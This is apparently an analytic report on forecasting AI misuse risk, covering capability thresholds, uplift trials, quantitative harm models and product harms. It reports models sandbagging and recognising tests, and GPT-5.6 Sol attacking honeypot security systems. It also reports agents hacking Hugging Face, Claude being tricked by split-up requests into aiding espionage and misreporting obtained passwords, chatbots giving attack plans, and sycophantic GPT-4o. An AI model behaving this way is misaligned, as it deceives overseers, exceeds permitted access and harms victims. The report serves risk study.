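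The institute also tests models on a range, a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to complete takeover. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent, a 30% chance of finishing would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step. A rate of 94% would give a 14% chance, and a rate of 98% would give 52%. Ten attempts are too few to tell these apart, so two models with nearly the same skill could look very different on the range. The range also had no defenders, and OpenAI's thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, so even a perfect result would not show whether a model had crossed one of them.

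OpenAI's own declarations followed this sequence in 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI declared | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Released the model with safeguards for that level |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra might meet the Critical threshold | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold |
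| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Planned to release the model with its advanced cyber abilities restricted to testers at first |

OpenAI based its August finding on Astra, reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also from OpenAI, gives another reason for the pause, a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Under the framework's text, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. With Astra, OpenAI held back the larger runs but continued smaller-scale work under the new controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still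 describing the update as future work.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the final verdict. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

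This is strong evidence of ability. But the threshold requires working attacks of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, and the published examples of expert-led tests cover a browser and an operating system. Someone had to judge that Astra could do the same in many other systems. That seems a reasonable inference, but other experts might have asked for tests on more systems first, which would have made the date later.

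About seven months passed between the first High declaration and the Critical one. At a doubling time of 8 months, task length would have grown 1.8-fold, and at 4.7 months, 2.8-fold. Yet the framework describes the step from High to Critical as going from automating known kinds of attack to breaking into many protected systems alone. Ability may have grown faster than either trend, which would fit the institute's results for newer models. The two dates may also be a poor measure of the distance between the thresholds. The February date was a precaution, and a company that tests one model at a time detects a crossing only when it tests the next model. GPT-5.6 Sol was High and Astra was Critical, so if ability grew smoothly, the crossing fell somewhere between them and has no exact date.

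### The biology record

In cybersecurity, the difficulty is partly that nobody agrees on what counts as crossing a threshold. A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking experts when an AI system would match a team of top virologists on a test of practical questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The target was clear and the forecasters knew the subject, but most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by the time the institute published its results.

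The experts were off by at least five years in predicting when AI would reach a benchmark score, which ought to be easier than predicting when it will gain a dangerous ability. They may have underestimated AI in general, or they may have thought that practical laboratory knowledge was too rarely written down for a model to learn.

The median expert in the study put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. If AI matched the top virologists on the test, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. Over ten years, these probabilities compound to about 3% and 14%.

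The experts' figures imply that they would have worried more in 2025 if they had known how good the models were. The figures don't show that the risk rose fivefold on the day o3 got its score. The experts gave the higher figure for an event they thought was years away, and they may have imagined AI that was much more capable in other ways too, with the test score as only one sign of it.

Anthropic's declarations in biology came in stages. It took its precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed CB-1. gentic.news reports that it then judged Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to have met CB-1 but not CB-2. One could date AI's ability to help novices make known weapons to 2025 or 2026, depending on whether the date should mark the first serious doubt or the first positive finding.

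### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model does its best in tests. OpenAI's framework calls it sandbagging when a model responds to evaluations very differently from how it performs in real conditions. The 2026 safety report found that models more often distinguish tests from real use. Reports of models recognising tests and behaving differently in them continued in December 2026.

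The formula for the crossing date gives a rough idea of how long sandbagging could delay detection. If a model handles tasks in testing only a quarter as long as those it could handle in real use, evaluators will see the crossing two doublings late, which is about 9 months at the faster cyber pace and 16 at the slower one. OpenAI's answer is to find ways of testing that get past sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. The upper estimate protects against the delay, but it requires guessing how much the model is holding back.

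The same problem affects tests of behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks along with "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that a model could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better aligned with its developers' intentions, and the size of the difference makes that plausible. But a model that recognised the honeypots as traps would also have left them alone. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators would need evidence that Astra did not suspect a test.

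The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected current methods of checking alignment to degrade further. He also expected models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them.

### Thresholds written in terms of loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposes a different kind of threshold, which does not depend on how a model behaves in a staged task. He argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and whose logarithm is the loss. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor models well enough to meet a specified milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*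 proposed shared safety standards.

Developers can forecast loss before training, so a company could know in advance whether a planned run would cross a limit on loss. The difficulty is deciding where to set that limit. According to The Free Press Journal, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. These figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below a loss of 0.8. One model began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

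Pachocki stressed that nobody could have easily known in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. So developers can know the loss at which a dangerous ability appears only after it has appeared. A developer could forecast precisely when its next model will reach a loss of 0.7 and still not know what that model will be able to do.

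Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers measure loss on different text, and chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. If he is right, evenly spaced loss limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability between safety checks.

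In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several tracking measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly the right metric but prefers it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would catch a model that reached 0.7 with unusually little compute, but it would not reflect what later reinforcement learning added.

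## From a crossed threshold to misuse: attackers, safeguards and defenders

Suppose everyone agrees that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The damage that follows still depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how often they try, how often they succeed and what each success costs the victims. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply these quantities to estimate the harm from one kind of attack. The team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage the risks of AI. In simplified notation, their formula is

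$$H = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $H$ is the expected harm in a year, $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each one makes, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from each success.

### Four factors and one test

The harm can vary a lot while the model stays the same. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. A new model then doubles the chance of success for any group that can use it.

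| Situation | Attacks a year | Average chance of success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 2% | $20 million |
| Every group uses the model | 1,000 | 4% | $40 million |
| Safeguards keep the model from half the groups | 1,000 | 3% | $30 million |
| Defenders also fix flaws, which halves every group's chance | 1,000 | 1.5% | $15 million |

The model would get the same score on a test of hacking skill in each of the last three rows, but the last row has less damage than before the model existed.

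Capability tests mostly help estimate $P$. They also help somewhat with $A$, because a group that automates its work can attack more often, and with $N$, because a model can let less skilled people carry out an attack. But no benchmark measures how many people want to attack, and the damage per success depends largely on the victims, for example whether they kept backups.

Tests don't fully determine $P$ either. SaferAI's method splits an attack into steps that must all succeed and multiplies their chances. If four steps have chances of 90%, 80%, 50% and 10%, the whole attack works 3.6% of the time. A model that raises the 10% step to 30% triples the overall chance to 10.8%, while one that makes the 90% step certain raises it only to 4%. A forecaster therefore needs to know which step a model helps with, which an overall hacking score doesn't show.

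### Uplift and a trial in a laboratory

The most direct way to find out what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* expresses uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

People in the comparison group still have a search engine and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and 5 means people do five times as well with it. The paper also recommends testing the model alone, to see whether people add anything to its answers.

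Measuring uplift as a ratio can mislead when few people succeed without AI. Raising the success rate from one in a million to five in a million is an uplift of 5, while raising it from 20% to 60% is an uplift of only 3. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the uplift is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, this can happen by chance. If 1% of people succeed with or without AI, a study with about 76 people in each group has a 25% chance of finding no successes without AI and at least one with it.

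*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

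The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks. Four people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). This gives an uplift of 0.79, but with only nine successes the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%. In the forecasting study on virology questions, most experts had underestimated the models, whereas here the forecasters overestimated the novices who used them. The virology results seem to be a reason to raise forecasts of model scores, but doing so would not by itself improve forecasts of what people do with the models.

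After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Other measures also suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. For the DNA task, however, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

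### What the trial leaves open

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect worth worrying about, but that is well outside the interval for a typical task. This is reassuring about the average novice in the summer of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about 2026 models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought had probably crossed its CB-1 threshold. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. They mention software that could connect a model to automated laboratory equipment, and newer models built for biology that make fewer errors with DNA sequences.

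The same model could help a trained biologist more than it helped the students, because a biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. RAND takes this as a sign of how far AI has lowered the barriers. But Casagrande was not a novice, and the demonstration stopped before the assembly, which most of Hong's participants found hard.

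Other features of the trial could have made success look easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to join them into one project. But participants had only eight weeks and no colleagues to ask. It is hard to know whether these differences made the uplift larger or smaller, since a model could also help someone set up a laboratory.

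The trial may have been too small to answer the question. At the success rates the researchers saw, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest dangerous effect, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. If a study falls short of that, a finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence that a model is safe.

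### Models that do well alone

A study of medical advice found an even larger gap between how well models do alone and how well people do with their help. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, who published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 after a 2025 preprint, asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what might be wrong in medical scenarios and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they chose.

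Models that were right nearly every time gave their users an uplift ratio of no more than about 1. People often left out details that the models needed, and they did not always take up correct suggestions. Standard tests of medical knowledge did not predict these failures. In their 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between results in tests and results in use an "evaluation gap".

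Someone planning an attack has more reason to persist than a member of the public in a short exercise, and may learn to get more out of a model over time, but the biology trial gives only limited support for this. Its participants had eight weeks and a four-hour course in using the models, yet heavy users were not significantly more successful at growing cells than light users, and 40% of the group with AI never uploaded an image to a model. As the weeks passed, people with AI also came to think it had helped them less.

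The gap between test scores and real use will matter less as models do more of the work themselves. A user can fail by describing symptoms incorrectly, but an attacker who hands an entire computer network to an AI agent avoids that kind of mistake. This is a reason to expect a wider gap in biology, where someone still has to do the work by hand, than in hacking.

### From hacking scores to dollars

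*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each, it first estimates the four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimates how the factors would change for attackers who use a model of a given ability.

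They measure ability with two benchmarks, the hacking challenges in Cybench and the real software flaws in BountyBench. They chose five tasks from each and ranked them by difficulty. An expert imagines a model that can solve every task up to a certain one, then estimates, for example, how many criminal groups would attack if they had it. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario.

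Because the work is so demanding, human experts did it for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the roles of five different experts, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. A computer then draws a value for each factor from the estimates, multiplies the values as in the formula, and repeats this many times to get a range of possible yearly losses in dollars.

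The team ran the final simulations in October 2025, when the best results were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At that level, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and they were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task. Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The team thinks this was partly because Claude estimated that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because it gave narrower ranges than the baseline.

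Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, and their results show how uncertain the figures are. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because such differences multiply, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The nine humans also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined model became more capable. The results are therefore least certain for more capable models, which a regulator would most want to know about.

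Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the exercise is useful because it makes assumptions explicit, so people who disagree can find out where. Their methodology paper cites American aviation rules, which require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer could in principle adopt a similar limit on expected damage. If the estimates implied a tenfold rise in damage but real losses did not rise, the team would know that something in the model was wrong.

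The risk models are also hard to use for forecasting today because their scale ends with the hardest task in each benchmark. Once an AI model solves all of these tasks, the estimated damage cannot rise, even if later models are more capable. A year after the simulations, GPT-6 Astra already scored 100% on a different hacking benchmark, ExploitBench.

### How the uncertainty multiplies

The biology trial can give a sense of how wide such estimates become. Suppose a new model changes each of the four factors, and that researchers know each change only as well as Hong and colleagues know the uplift on a typical task. The top of their interval is 2.62 and the bottom is 0.74, so it is $2.62/0.74 \approx 3.5$ times as wide as it is low. If the four errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the squares of their widths on that scale add up. Four equal widths make a total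 that is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as wide, which in ordinary terms means squaring the ratio:

$$3.54^{\sqrt{4}} = 3.54^2 \approx 12.5$$

The harm would rise by a factor of about 3.8, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 13. If yearly damage is now $1 billion, that interval puts it between about $1.1 billion and $13 billion with the model. The lower figure might not justify holding back a useful product, but the higher one probably would.

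Suppose a perfect capability test removes all uncertainty about the chance of success. The other three factors are still uncertain, so the upper end of the interval is $3.54^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 9$ times the lower end, down from 12.5 times. Better testing of models helps, but most of the uncertainty is about attackers and victims.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the four errors are independent. An expert who overestimates criminals' enthusiasm for AI would probably overestimate both the number of attackers and the number of attempts. If all four errors always had the same direction and proportion, the interval would run from 0.3 to 47, with the upper end about 157 times the lower. Murray and colleagues try to capture such links by drawing all the factors in one simulation from the same expert.

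### What attackers have done

Records of real misuse are more useful here than further estimates, but they are incomplete. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to break into 17 organisations in a month, steal their data and demand payments of up to $500,000. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. The AI found vulnerabilities, moved through the victims' networks and extracted data with little human oversight.

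According to Anthropic's own report, the group went after about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. The attackers convinced Claude that they were testing an organisation's defences, and broke the work into small requests that each looked harmless. Claude made mistakes that slowed them down, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and improved its systems for detecting this kind of use.

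The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work AI did. It is weak evidence of uplift, because a state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked the same targets without AI. AI may have helped by allowing more attempts. If human work limited the group, and people now do only 10–20% of it, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. A test that measured only the chance of success on one target would miss this increase.

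In the extortion case, AI seems to have increased the number of capable attackers, since the criminal might not have managed the attacks alone. But even in well-documented cases, investigators have to guess what would have happened without the model, because there is no control group.

Terrorist groups also use AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to study failed attacks, try out tactics and improve its security. The article also covers a report of 18 November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Its investigators tested four chatbots (Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude) and got workable plans for terrorist attacks from every one of them. No known case had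 yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that safety researchers warn about.

Most terrorism scholars in this debate expect gradual change. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operational capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens the more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning. They add that small gains can compound over time. Former Boko Haram members describe gains of this kind, which would not register as crossing a threshold.

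It is hard to tell from crime statistics how much AI has added to cybercrime. Murray and colleagues note that attackers reveal little, victims sometimes hide attacks to protect their reputations, and values for the same quantity vary widely between sources. If total losses from cybercrime rose, it would also be unclear how much of the rise came from AI.

### What safeguards and defenders change

Developers can reduce several factors at once by making a model harder to misuse. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes safeguards for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer can remove dangerous research from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests even when users disguise them, screen requests and answers, and watch for users who keep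 asking about dangerous subjects. Casper thinks a developer who does all of this well can make a model very secure, though not perfectly secure.

The Government Accountability Office's results suggest that developers had not yet got that far by November 2026, at least for attack planning. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their formula because they reasoned that determined attackers could get past most of them. They would add safeguards as a fifth factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model. This probability is probably well below 1 for the best-protected closed models and close to 1 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Casper says that removing an open model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that the website Hugging Face already hosts about 15,000 models with their safeguards removed.

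The usual measure of a safeguard is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates of this kind. They propose multiplying the share of requests that get through by how common such requests are:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of all requests}$$

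Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud and 80% of requests for help with poisons. Suppose also that one request in 100 is about fraud and one in 10,000 is about poisons. (These figures are invented.) Out of a billion requests, the model answers 100,000 about fraud and 20,000 about poisons, so the safeguard with the higher refusal rate lets through five times as many harmful answers. These counts still don't measure harm, since one answer about poisons could matter more than thousands about fraud. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity.

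Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos 5 helps some of them do this. Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their estimates because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Attackers also adapt to defences. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and lock victims' files but now increasingly just steals them, so a risk model built on its old methods would soon be out of date.

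Equal access to AI can still change the balance between attackers and defenders. Suppose that each side takes 100 days on average to find a particular flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day, and that everyone needs another 30 days to install the repair. Attackers find the flaw first half the time. When defenders find it first, attackers still have a 26% chance of finding it before the repair is in place, so they can exploit 63% of flaws overall. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast at finding flaws but installation still takes 30 days, attackers can exploit 97.5% of them. In that case, defenders would gain more from faster installation than from a better model.

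### Does slow adoption protect people?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which is much slower than models improve. Companies have to redesign their work, and regulators and customers have to trust the results, as happened with electricity over several decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which leaves time to notice problems and respond.

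Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. An email that asks someone to click on a link could be marketing or phishing, depending on who sends it and why. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and secure computer systems, and strengthen those that already exist against human attackers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers say they have no special expertise in AI, makes a similar argument from the history of environmental alarms. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the necessary measures are closer at hand than either side in the debate believes.

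The biology trial fits the view that practical obstacles slow the effects of AI. Even with eight weeks, a full laboratory and models without safety classifiers, very few novices completed the core tasks. The terrorism research fits it too, since most of it describes groups using AI to do familiar things somewhat better.

Slow adoption protects people from harms that come from relying on AI too soon, but in cases of misuse it mostly delays the defenders. A hospital that wants to use AI for its security has to find a budget, check the product and train its staff, whereas a criminal can start using it immediately, without waiting for an institution to adopt it.

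Rare disasters add to the problem because they depend on the most dangerous user, not the typical one. Suppose 10,000 people have access to a dangerous ability, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 9.5% a year. Limiting access to 100 people reduces it to 0.1%. Average uplift among ordinary users would look unremarkable in both cases.

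Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for common crimes such as fraud, where damage builds up over many attempts and defenders can learn from each one. It is weaker for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, where the first success could be a disaster. Their emphasis on strengthening ordinary defences still seems right in both cases, because stronger defences would make more attempts fail no matter which model the attacker used.

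### What can be foreseen and what can't

Casper co-wrote a study, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, on how a major terrorist attack that used AI might happen. In the study, an attack is major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar figures to define a critical incident.

In the Harvard Gazette interview, Casper says two things about such an attack are fairly easy to predict. It would probably involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the risks companies and government institutes already concentrate on. And the attackers would probably use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. Both predictions could be wrong, but they are specific enough to act on. A government could, for example, stock medical supplies and help hospitals secure their computers without knowing which model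 an attacker will use.

The date is much harder to predict. Casper expects that "something's eventually going to happen" and thinks there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not now. He doesn't give a probability for any particular period, so a year without an incident wouldn't show whether he was right. He is more certain about hacking, where AI-assisted attacks are already common, than about biology and chemistry, where there is less open research and no major incident to learn from.

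Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not show when an attack will happen. If major attacks happened at random at an average rate of 0.3 a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 26% in the next year and 45% in the next two. But the 90% interval for the date of the first attack would run from about two months to ten years from now. A government that knew the rate exactly could use it to decide how much to spend on preparing, but would still have to be ready at all times.

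## Harm that capability tests do not announce: product changes, users and autonomous agents

Some harm from AI does not depend on a model crossing a capability threshold. A company can hurt people by changing how a chatbot talks or where a feature appears, without giving the model any new ability. A fault too rare to show up in testing can happen every day once hundreds of millions of people use the product. In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

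### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the older version on Monday.

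The problem came from post-training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

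OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the automated and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

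The A/B test was a weak check because thumbs-up ratings were both a reward signal in training and one of the measures in the test. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do better in a test that counts those ratings.

Forecasts of training loss or capabilities would not have helped, because the flattery came from post-training and falls outside the areas that OpenAI's danger thresholds cover.

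OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update had reached all of them and led one in 100,000 to do something rash, that would be 5,000 people, yet a test with 10,000 users would have had a 90% chance of including none of them.

### An edit button on X

Around the end of December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit pictures on the site in one step with Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs other people had posted, and the results often appeared in public replies. In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days (roughly 190 a minute), including about 23,000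 that appeared to show children.

Software that undresses people in photographs had existed for years, so testing whether Grok could do it would have revealed no new capability. But Grok let anyone on X, a large social network, do it without effort and in front of the victim's own followers. X first limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It could have imposed both limits before launching the feature.

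### Habits that outlast the test

OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback on GPT-4o and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, is the best-known controlled study of these changes.

Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The groups differed in how people talked with the chatbot (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice) and in what they talked about (anything they liked, personal subjects or impersonal ones). The study collected more than 300,000 messages, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot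 and problematic use.

Voice at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who had open-ended ones. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less.

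The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, however, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more, rather than becoming lonely because of it. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study can help compare kinds of chatbot use, but it can't show how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT.

Four weeks is long for an experiment of this kind but short compared with the time a habit can take to grow. Someone who starts with 10 minutes a day and uses the chatbot 10% more each week would reach about 15 minutes a day after four weeks, which still looks harmless, but two hours a day after six months. A test that lasts one conversation would show nothing unusual. Testers who grade one answer at a time would also miss the problem, because each sympathetic reply can be a good answer and still do harm if the chatbot gradually replaces a person's friends.

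A longer trial would struggle to keep up with new releases, as a long uplift study would. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it would have replaced any one version twice before a six-month trial of that version ended. The way people use a model changes too. OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier.

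### Once in ten million uses

Other faults escape testing because they are rare. If a fault occurs with probability $p$ on each use, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ uses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

The table applies this to a fault that occurs once in ten million uses.

| Uses | Expected number of faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
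| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |

If a model fails once in 10 million uses, a developer that runs 100,000 tests will almost certainly see no failures, but a billion uses will produce about 100. If 500 million weekly users send two messages each, they reach a billion uses in one week. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which would allow up to about 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

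In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by using the probability that a prompt will produce a bad answer, not just whether it did. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* uses the same kind of probability. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token, even if the model never produces the text in testing. Most prompts have a tiny probability of producing a bad answer, but a few have a much larger one, and these cause most of the bad answers when millions of people use the model.

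The researchers found that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows, as a branch of statistics called extreme value theory would suggest. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the highest probability one would expect among $n$ prompts, the pattern amounts to

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx K n^{-c}$$

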